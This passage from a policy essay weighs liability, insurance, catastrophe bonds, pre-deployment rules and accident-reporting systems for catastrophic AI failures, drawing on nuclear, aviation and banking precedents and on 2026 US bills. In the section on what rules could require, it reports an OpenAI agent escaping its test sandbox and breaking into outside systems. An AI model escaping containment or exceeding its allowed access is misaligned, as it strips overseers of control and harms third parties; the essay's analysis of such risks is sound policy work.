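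Friedman hopes companies would monitor each other, share safety tools, agree on audits and form joint insurance funds, as many large US law firms have done. He would add an antitrust exemption if they needed one. But each rival in the example has only $5 billion at stake and would prefer the others to pay. The rivals would also need to see inside a competitor that has good reason to keep its work secret.

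Friedman considers whether firms would take more risks if their competitors shared the cost of the harm they cause. His simplest safeguard is to make competitors pay only after the firm at fault has exhausted its own assets, so that its potential loss stays the same. He adds that firms already take risks at the public's expense when they cannot pay for the damage. Competitors are at least better placed than the public to do something about those risks.

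Shared liability may raise less money than intended. An AI catastrophe would probably scare investors away from every AI company, so the rivals' value could collapse just when they had to pay. Shared liability also doesn't guarantee good monitoring, since the brokers who paid for HanMag's mistake had not prevented it.

### The nuclear precedent

US nuclear operators are already required to help pay for each other's large accidents. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when private insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident. The act required operators to buy insurance and capped their liability. Since a 1975 amendment, operators have also had to contribute when damage from an accident at another plant exceeds that plant's insurance. In 2024, each plant had about $500 million of its own insurance, and operators could be charged up to about $166 million per reactor beyond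 that. With about 95 reactors, roughly $16 billion was available to cover an accident.

Operators owe nothing above the limit, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. The limit is low for a severe accident. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $190 billion at the time.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. This is the kind of monitoring Friedman wants. Shared liability may have encouraged it, but the operators also knew that another accident could turn the public and regulators against the whole industry.

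Weil thinks Price-Anderson would be a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so the government can take on the remaining risk without inviting recklessness. Nobody can yet write rules that would make a very capable AI system safe, so Weil wants developers or their private insurers to bear the risk of catastrophe. A liability cap would also make the judgment-proof problem worse. If the law capped the liability of the firm in Ball's example at $100 billion, its expected loss would fall from $8 billion to $1 billion.

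CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* nevertheless recommends that Congress prepare a similar federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that would strike many policyholders at once. The backstop would come in stages, alongside better loss data and independent checks of AI systems. It would help victims and make insurance easier to buy, but whether it made developers more careful would depend on what they paid for it.

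### Insurers as private regulators

An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge riskier firms more, inspect firms, require safety measures, pay for research or refuse cover. Weil would require AI developers to hold more liability insurance as their systems become more dangerous. A company that could neither get this insurance nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy its system. He admits that this requirement is partly ex ante regulation.

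Firms will not buy such cover voluntarily. For the firm in Ball's example, full insurance would cost at least $50 billion, the insurer's expected payout, but would protect the owners from an expected loss of only $8 billion. If the law required the firm to buy the policy, and the insurer could see whether the firm had taken the $20 billion precaution, taking it would cut the premium by about $50 billion, more than the precaution costs. If the insurer could not tell, it would charge the same premium either way, and the firm would have even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, because the insurer would now pay for the damage.

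*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when the insurer's efforts outweigh this loss of caution, which economists call moral hazard. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer, though he states that the company did not fund the research. He finds that insurance has the most potential against catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, where market pressure is weakest.

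Insurers do not always use that potential. Some have underpriced risks to win customers, and others have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid lawsuits. Trout expects a broad insurance requirement covering routine AI risks to work worse than a narrow one for catastrophes. He would prefer a single specialist insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. It could learn a lot about the risk and would not have to cut prices to compete. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since the risk would then stay inside the company.

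Insurers are moving toward excluding such risks instead of pricing them. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, for use in some other kinds of liability policy, that applies to almost any use of AI. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging attacks by states. CSIS attributes part of the difficulty of insuring AI to missing data on how often losses happen and how large they are. This problem is worst for catastrophes, because insurers cannot wait for a long record of them.

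An insurer might also be unable to pay. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $750 billion of capital in total in 2025. A $5 trillion loss would be more than six times that amount, so an insurer that promised to cover it would be no more able to pay than the AI company. The insurer could still reduce the risk by inspecting its clients, but it too would have a reason to ignore the part of the loss it could never pay.

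Catastrophe bonds avoid the risk of non-payment by collecting the money in advance. Investors buy a bond with a high yield and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* presents such bonds as a way to bring hedge funds and other large investors into the market for extreme AI risk. The yield would be a public estimate of the danger before any disaster, and it could rise if a developer became careless. But the bonds can pay out only what investors put in, and their yields, like share prices, are a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

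*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) proposes that the government insure developers against catastrophe and charge each one a compulsory fee based on its risk. This could work even if the government could never compensate the victims, because the fee would give developers a reason to reduce risk before any near miss or trial. In Ball's example, the $20 billion precaution would be worth taking if it cut the developer's fee from $50 billion to zero.

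Somebody would still have to estimate the risk. Trout would survey experts, including the developers themselves, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what others will answer, and experts are rewarded for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy when others are honest. But developers could undermine the survey by coordinating their answers to keep the fee low, and honest experts could all be wrong about a disaster that none of them has seen.

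### Tort law in a supporting role

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in 2024 that tort law should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates advanced AI. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms and worried that legal doctrine would develop too slowly. Weil's article responded that legislatures could set the liability rules early, and that companies' expectation of paying is what matters and does not have to wait for a judgment.

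Ramakrishnan has since developed his side of the argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where he defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers. He prefers it to strict liability partly because it takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to people who do not pay for it. He would also make it easier to sue when a system malfunctions. For example, if an AI system behaved much as a criminal would, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

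But Ramakrishnan thinks no change to liability rules would be enough. Society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their own systems, and the fear of lawsuits discourages them from looking for those dangers or disclosing them. He therefore calls liability on its own inadequate and in some respects "perverse". He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to make developers investigate and reduce the risks properly.

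Weil, by contrast, thinks strict liability would encourage safety research, because a company that must pay for accidents gains from any new way to prevent them. Both effects are plausible, since they concern different research. A company gains from a cheaper way to make a system safe, but it may lose from a report showing that a system already on sale is dangerous. Under Weil's rule, an internal estimate that the system in the clinical trial carried a 0.2% chance of catastrophe would be excellent evidence for the $2 billion award, and a company that never made the estimate would be harder to sue.

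This favors using liability together with required testing. If every developer has to look for dangers and report them, none can protect itself by staying ignorant. (Shavell himself compared liability with regulation and found uses for both.)

### The liability proposals of autumn 2026

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have both argued for this approach. But legal experts told her that current law might not be strong enough, and few precedents establish who pays when an AI agent does damage nobody intended. The developer shaped the system and the user gave it instructions, so each can blame the other.

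Two proposals in Congress would make the law clearer. One is the CLAIM Act, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as draft legislation on October 7, 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents harm them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The Senate proposal had gone slightly further. By October 1, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The bill's prospects were uncertain. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) describes Hawley's call for new AI regulation as a break with much of his party and the White House.

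The AI Agent Accountability Act, a US bill, would amend the main federal law against hacking, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

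OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have broadly shielded AI companies from liability, but in May 2026 it withdrew that support and backed mandatory outside audits instead, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026).

Easier lawsuits would make firms take more account of harms they can afford to pay for. The lawsuits would have less effect on the risk of a $5 trillion disaster, because a firm that lost the case could not pay the damages. The Senate bill also provides for criminal penalties, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison. An executive cannot avoid prison by letting the company go bankrupt, so this threat could deter some risks that damages cannot. A conviction would still require a court that was working after the disaster and a prosecutor who could prove what the executive knew.

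## The view that safety rules must apply before deployment

A court can punish a company only after the harm, and only if the court still works. Advocates of ex ante regulation therefore want rules that apply before deployment. For example, a government could forbid a power company to hand its grid to an AI system until its engineers have shown that they can still run the grid by hand. The protection from this rule would not depend on how much the company was worth or on anyone suing.

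Such rules also delay or forbid things that would have done no harm, so they need a justification.

### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gave four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He was writing about accidents in general, but these considerations apply fairly easily to catastrophic AI failures.

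Liability often makes better use of knowledge than regulation does. A company that builds an AI system usually knows better than a regulator how the system works and what it would cost to make it safer, and it will use that knowledge if it has to pay for harm. A regulator with worse information may ban something harmless or miss something dangerous, and it tends to set one standard for everyone. If one hospital uses an AI system to schedule its cleaners and another uses it to set drug doses, a single rule will probably be too strict for the first or too lax for the second, while liability rises with the harm each could cause.

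The company's knowledge advantage over government is smaller for catastrophes. It knows its own test results, but it may know little about how thousands of copies of its system would interact inside other firms, and a government may know more about nuclear or biological threats. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage companies from looking for dangers also supports rules before deployment in these cases.

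The ability to pay points strongly toward rules, since the worst failures could make even a very rich developer judgment-proof.

The threat of liability also deters firms less when they are likely to escape a lawsuit, as they are when harm is as hard to trace as it is with social media. National borders make escape more likely. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives bad advice, the local company may well be liable, but the law has not settled whether the American developer is too. If a failure destroyed the courts, no firm could be sued.

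The cost of running the system favors liability at first sight. Lawsuits cost money only when somebody has suffered harm, whereas a regulator has to test hundreds of systems that would never have hurt anyone. But this cost is small compared with a catastrophe. A testing program that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion loss by just 0.02 percentage points. (Delays to useful products could cost far more than the regulator's budget.)

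Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. By his tests, the case for rules is strongest for the worst AI failures and weakest for everyday ones, such as a chatbot quoting the wrong refund policy, because the customer knows who caused the loss and the company can easily pay.

### Why economists often recommend both

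Drug companies have to test a drug before selling it, and patients can still sue them afterwards. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) explained why a society might want both. Regulators don't know how much harm each firm could do, so rules alone leave some firms too careless. Liability alone is also too weak, because some firms cannot pay or never face a lawsuit. With both, the rule sets a minimum level of care for every firm, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the more dangerous firms to take more.

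Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached similar advice even for a firm that can pay for everything and always faces a lawsuit. Their reason is that a firm cannot know in advance how much care a court will demand. Under a negligence rule, the firm chooses its level of precaution, x, to minimize

C(x) + A(x)R(x)

C is the cost of the precautions, A is the expected harm, and R is the chance that a court would later judge the precautions inadequate. Spending more on precautions reduces both the expected harm and the chance that the firm will have to pay for it. A firm that is nearly sure what courts will require spends slightly more than that to be safe. A firm that has almost no idea may spend too little, because it might not be held liable.

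In an invented example, each extra $1 million a firm spends on precaution cuts expected harm by about 39%. Society's total cost is lowest when the firm spends $10 million, which leaves $2 million of expected harm. The firm thinks every standard in the range shown is equally likely.

| What the firm expects | What it spends |
| --- | --- |
| Courts will demand $9–11 million | $10.5 million |
| Courts will demand $2–18 million | $9.2 million |
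| The same, with a legal minimum of $8 million | $10.0 million |
| The same, with a legal minimum of $10 million | $10.4 million |

When the firm spends only $9.2 million, the expected harm is about $3 million. A legal minimum of $8 million corrects this underspending, even though it is below the ideal of $10 million, because the firm knows that no court will accept less than the minimum. At $10 million of precaution, the firm's chance of losing in court rises from 50% to 80%, so it has more to gain from preventing the harm. Setting the minimum at the ideal would make the firm overspend.

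Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, completed the argument by adding one further mild assumption. D'Antoni and Tabbach, in *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, found that using both liability and safety regulation may also be best when money cannot fully compensate victims, as with death or serious injury.

The advice to set a low minimum does not apply to irreversible catastrophe. If no lawsuit could succeed afterwards, R is zero and the firm spends only the required minimum. With a minimum of $8 million, the expected harm would then be about $5.4 million, so the rule would have to require the full $10 million. Kolstad and colleagues themselves suggested that rules alone may be appropriate when a harm is so new that people don't understand its consequences but suspect they would be catastrophic. They also assume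 that the regulator knows its own standard and enforces it perfectly, which is optimistic for AI.

### What the rules could require

Lawmakers can choose among several instruments, which act at different moments and need different evidence.

| Instrument | When it acts | What someone has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit on the speed of development | During development, before the dangerous system exists | Capabilities are growing faster than people can make them safe |
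| Mandatory tests | After training and before use | The test can reveal the danger |
| Approval before release | Before release, which waits for the decision | The developer must show that the system is safe enough |
| Power to block a model | At release, or later if the law allows | The government must show that the system is too dangerous |
| Duty of care | From design onward, though courts usually enforce it after harm | The developer failed to take reasonable precautions |

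The difference between requiring approval and letting the government block a system matters a great deal when a failure cannot be undone. If the test results are unclear, a system that needs approval stays off the market, whereas one that the government has to block goes on sale.

Rules that apply only at release can also come too late. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment, and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's AI platform. The agent used two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, and OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An approval rule for new products would not have covered this, because the company was still testing. That month Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to set up a framework for testing AI before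 deployment. Such a framework would also need to cover how companies carry out the tests.

A House bill would instead let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The government could use this power after deployment, so it would help with dangers that only appear in use, but not if the damage took minutes.

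A limit on the speed of development takes effect earliest and requires the least evidence about any particular system. It could therefore reduce dangers that a test would miss, but it also delays every harmless system.

### How the United States licensed its pilots

For about two decades after the Wright brothers' 1903 flight, American pilots needed no license and nobody had to inspect their aircraft, as Bauranov recounts in *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*. Much of the flying was barnstorming, in which pilots performed stunts at county fairs. In 1923, barnstormers had 179 accidents, which killed 85 people.

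The barnstormers fiercely opposed federal licensing because they feared they could not work under it. Aircraft manufacturers wanted it because they hoped to sell planes to airlines, and people who associated flying with death would not buy tickets. A careful manufacturer could not solve this problem alone, since passengers had no good way to tell a sound aircraft from a dangerous one, and a rival's crash could frighten them away from flying altogether.

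Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926 at the urging of aircraft manufacturers. The act required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, enforce air traffic rules and promote the industry. By the end of the 1920s, aviation still had about one fatal accident per million miles flown, a rate that would mean 20 fatal airliner crashes a day at today's traffic volumes. During the 1930s, the rate fell to about a tenth of its late-1920s level.

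This is encouraging, but it does not prove that licensing caused the fall. Airlines also bought better aircraft in the 1930s, and scheduled flights replaced stunt flying, which would have lowered the average even if no pilot had become more careful. The rate fell about tenfold again by the 1950s and once more by the 1970s, so some of the first drop may have been ordinary improvement in a young technology.

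Aviation is also a poor model for preventing irreversible catastrophe, because Congress acted after two decades of crashes. The license applied before each flight, but inspectors knew what to check partly because earlier planes had fallen apart. Regulators trying to prevent a catastrophic AI failure would have no earlier catastrophe of that kind to learn from.

Bauranov writes that Waymo's chief executive has expressed support for regulation, while Tesla resists standardized reporting and outside oversight. He adds that states compete for self-driving companies by loosening their rules, so the state with the loosest rules in effect sets the national minimum. Federal rules would prevent this only if the regulator had enough staff to enforce them, and the federal road-safety agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

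### The costs of acting early

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against strong precaution in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify extraordinary regulation. They object to interventions that restrict people on the basis of predicted harm, burden companies that are not directly responsible for it, or bypass the normal process of making law. They don't rule out such interventions, but the more of these features one has, the stronger the justification they want.

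Narayanan and Kapoor compare restrictions on AI with efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Those efforts took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and they worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and both rival states and models that anyone may download can match the leading systems within months. A government that wanted to keep a capability out of circulation would also have to control those downloads, and eventually what researchers may publish. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such controls to say where they would stop.

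Their historical examples are worth taking seriously. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making information on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations lifted the encryption rules, and encryption later made online banking and shopping possible. If the government had kept its restrictions, people would have missed these benefits without knowing it.

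Imperfect tests add to the cost of pre-deployment rules because they block some safe systems. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new AI systems are dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of the dangerous systems and 10% of the safe ones. A regulator who relies on this test blocks 107 systems, 99 of them safe, and lets two dangerous ones through. If each dangerous system would do $50 billion of damage on average, the test is worthwhile as long as delaying a safe system costs less than about $4 billion. This figure falls to about $400 million if only one system in 1,000 is dangerous, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth.

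Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, as they also argued in their earlier essay. When worms began to spread through the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and installed updates faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them. To guard against biological weapons, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker had used AI.

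They admit this will involve some harm. Teenagers brought down large websites before defenses caught up, and government action might have reduced the damage. They also think the US government has neglected resilience because building it requires many agencies to cooperate, which Washington does badly. They accept some modest early measures, such as voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders more time.

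Much of the essay concerns misuse, where a criminal or hostile state does the harm and the AI company only supplied the tool. Its objection about burdening the wrong party has less force when a firm delegates control to an AI system and the system fails, because the firm chose to delegate and is the party responsible. The argument about leaks is also weaker here, because a law can require banks to keep human approval for very large transfers even if anyone can download the software that would replace it.

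### Harms that no rule foresaw

Tran thinks scholars and lawmakers have focused too much on prevention. AI systems adapt, depend on changing data and behave differently in different settings, so even a very detailed list of risks will miss harms that appear only in real use. People often cannot say how likely such harms are, or even what they would be. Tran therefore wants more attention to who is responsible after harm occurs, how victims are compensated, and what to do when the harm crosses borders.

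Tran looks for models in compensation schemes for vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents, and in how international bodies handle financial crises. Tran draws on them for ideas such as strict liability and shared funds that pay victims without settling every question of fault. But Tran proposes no particular institution, because countries racing each other to build AI are unlikely to agree on one.

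This is a good argument against relying only on prevention, because a regulator who writes a list of forbidden behaviors in 2026 will probably have the wrong list in 2028. The argument is weaker against rules that do not depend on predicting the failure. A hospital that must keep paper copies of its drug charts is better off whether the computers fail because of a bad update, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of. Rules can also require companies to introduce a new system in one region before the others, so that an unexpected failure stays small.

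Tran recognizes that compensation is also limited, because a catastrophic harm would exceed any single state's capacity to remedy it. Payments to survivors may be fair and necessary, but they don't restore what an irreversible catastrophe has destroyed.

### Resilience where recovery is impossible

Resilience can stop a failure from becoming irreversible. In the earlier example of the land registry, an offline copy of the records would have let the registry recover in about a week instead of losing them permanently. The copy has to exist before the failure, and a government can require it, so some of the best resilience measures are themselves rules that apply before any failure.

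Suppose AI systems have a 1% chance each year of causing a serious failure, and that society could not recover from one in ten of these. Over 20 years, the chance of an irreversible failure is about 2%. Backups and manual skills that reduced the unrecoverable share to one in fifty would cut that chance to about 0.4%. Safety rules that halved the number of serious failures would alone cut it to about 1%, and doing both would cut it to about 0.2%.

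But if every serious failure is unrecoverable, the chance of one within 20 years is about 18%, and backups do nothing to reduce it. Only prevention helps, as Wildavsky's condition that errors be small implies. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, such as worms and attacks on websites, all left plenty of people able to repair the damage. Their approach is persuasive for failures of that kind, and it probably covers most of what businesses will do with AI.

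### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had passed none of the main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fourth proposal, which a group of senators was negotiating in September, would override state AI laws.

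| Proposal | Stage | Who tests the models | Main powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Representative Trahan | Independent organizations | Blocking, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill from Senator Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, blocking and limits on the pace of development |
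| Senate duty-of-care draft | No text by mid-September | Still in dispute | Duty to design against catastrophe, and blocking that companies can challenge in court |

The original FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties when it went to House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revised version. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval rule in effect writes the Trump administration's current practice into law. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

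The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, goes furthest. Its tests would apply before a company uses a model internally, as well as before it sells one, so it covers some dangers the other bills might miss. Its regulator could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

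Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### Whether companies could agree to slow down

The leading AI companies could all agree to develop their systems more slowly without waiting for Congress. If the careful and careless firms in the earlier example both promised to make the same checks, neither would lose ground to the other, and the shared risk would fall. But each could gain by secretly breaking the promise, and a company that never joined could overtake both. The agreement would therefore need inspections, and enough of the leading companies would have to join.

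An agreement among AI companies to slow down might also be illegal. US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce, since customers usually get worse products or higher prices. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

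Similar public statements are not enough to prove an agreement, since executives can reach the same opinion separately. An actual agreement would be harder to defend. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. Courts are more tolerant of shared technical standards, so companies would probably face less legal risk in agreeing on how to test a system than in agreeing on when to release it.

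A government limit avoids much of this legal risk, because companies that obey the same order have not made a deal with each other. The SAFE AI Act's limits on pace would work this way. They would also let a careful manager slow down without losing market share to American rivals. A developer in China could continue at full speed unless its government set a similar limit.

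## Learning from other people's accidents and near misses

People who write safety rules need to know something about the danger. Supporters of vicarious learning think much of this knowledge can come from other people's accidents and from near misses. Their best examples are airlines and nuclear power plants, which learned to share information about both.

### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

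*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways organizations learn about events they have seen once or not at all.

An organization can learn several lessons from a single accident or near miss by examining more of the details and letting people with different jobs and aims interpret what happened. After a bad landing, a mechanic may look at the brakes, while a psychologist asks how long the crew had been awake and a union official asks why they were on their fifth flight that day.

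An organization can also study events that nearly happened, or imagine events that never did. Suppose an airport handles a million flights without a collision. This record fits a risk of zero, but it would not be very surprising if the risk were two in a million. Now suppose that the airport also had 40 close encounters, and that experts think about one in a hundred such encounters ends in a collision. The risk is then about 0.4 in a million, and the airport has learned this without anyone getting hurt. (The answer is only as good as the experts' "one in a hundred".)

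Managers can take a near miss as proof of danger or as proof that their safeguards work, and in some experiments near misses have made people more willing to take risks. March and colleagues did not promise that their methods would produce true beliefs or ensure an organization's survival.

### Airlines, banks and rockets

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US commercial airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been with the formula −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An event with a single cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores about 1.39. Airlines whose recent events had more varied causes had fewer events afterwards. A difference of one standard deviation in variety went with about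 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

An airline executive gave an example of why variety among accidents might help. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots had an accident after taking off without de-icing, and a maintenance crew forgot to put covers back on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. A thorough investigation found that the airline's emphasis on leaving on time had influenced both the pilot and the mechanics, although the accidents looked unrelated. If pilots had caused both accidents, managers might have blamed the pilots and looked no further.

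These results concern an airline's own failures. To measure other airlines' experience, Haunschild and Sullivan used the total miles flown by the industry. Airlines with many types of aircraft had about two fewer events per 100,000 departures when that total doubled, but airlines with few types showed no such benefit. This is weak evidence of learning from others' accidents, since aircraft and regulation also improved as the miles added up. Haunschild and Sullivan also mention a lesson that did not spread. British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, but Air France, the only other airline flying Concorde, had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

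In *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, Kim and Miner (2007) asked whether US commercial banks survived better after other banks, or thrifts (savings institutions that mainly make home loans), had failed or nearly failed. Only other organizations can learn from a bank's failure, because the failed bank no longer exists. Surviving banks had many cases to learn from, since more than 1,600 US banks failed or needed federal help between 1980 and 1994.

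Kim and Miner found that failures and near-failures in a bank's own area helped it survive more than those elsewhere did. This makes sense, because a banker in Houston had probably lent to the same kinds of oil companies as the bank across the street and knew why it had collapsed. But survival is an imperfect measure of learning, because a bank may also last longer by picking up a failed neighbor's customers.

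In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they still had 89% of the knowledge from a failure but only 34% of that from a success. If they kept losing knowledge from a failure at that rate, half would be gone in about six years and about 95% in 25, so they would have forgotten most of what they knew about a danger that returns once in a generation.

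The same research suggests that organizations learn little from near misses. During a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis in 2002, a piece of insulation broke off and damaged a booster, but NASA, the US space agency, hardly investigated because the mission succeeded. Insulation broke off again when Columbia launched in January 2003, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) recounts that the Columbia investigation produced 29 recommendations. NASA already had most of the same evidence from the Atlantis launch a few months earlier.

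There is also some doubt about the statistical evidence for learning from failure. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated random data in which nobody learned anything. They then ran a common test that relates performance to running totals of past successes and failures, and it still showed strong learning from failure. This happens because the count of successes rises between one failure and the next, so each failure comes when that count is at its highest for the stretch. The count of failures then goes up, and a new run of successes usually begins. The test therefore makes it look as though successes cause failures and past failures prevent new ones.

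Bennett and Snyder applied a better test to about 112,000 US liver transplants and found no sign that a patient's death made the hospital's next operation safer. They list the airline and rocket studies among those with similar designs, but don't say the findings are false. The airline study is probably less affected by the problem, because its main result concerns the variety of causes and it counts only the last three years, which is similar to the remedy Bennett and Snyder recommend. The rocket percentages deserve less confidence.

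Other evidence suggests that lessons fade. Haunschild and Sullivan fitted their data best by giving full weight to events from one year earlier, two thirds to those from two years earlier, one third to those from three years earlier, and none to older events. Drug companies that made a serious error between 1997 and 2004 filed fewer patents and did more testing afterwards, but their caution wore off, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). A lesson probably lasts longer if somebody turns it into a rule or a redesigned part, because then nobody has to remember the accident.

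Firms that copy each other can also learn the wrong thing. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, points out that failed firms drop out of view, while books and the business press focus on successful ones. Suppose 100 firms stop checking their AI systems' work, and 30 of them collapse while 70 grow quickly. A consultant who visits the industry five years later sees only the 70 survivors and recommends that everyone skip the checks. To correct this bias, someone has to deliberately collect information about the failures.

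### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

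The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. As AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, the FAA recognized that pilots would trust the program less because the FAA also punishes them. It therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, and NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 15, 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report becomes a warning.

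1. Somebody involved in aviation sends a report. Of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260.
2. The reporter gets limited protection. The FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the violation was accidental, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified. The person must also have had no violations in the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days.
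3. Two NASA analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read the report within five working days. They may telephone the reporter to ask for details.
4. The analysts remove everything that could identify the reporter. They send back the part of the form with the person's name on it, as proof of filing, and eventually destroy the original report.
5. If the report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, such as an airport or an FAA office. It also puts selected reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter.

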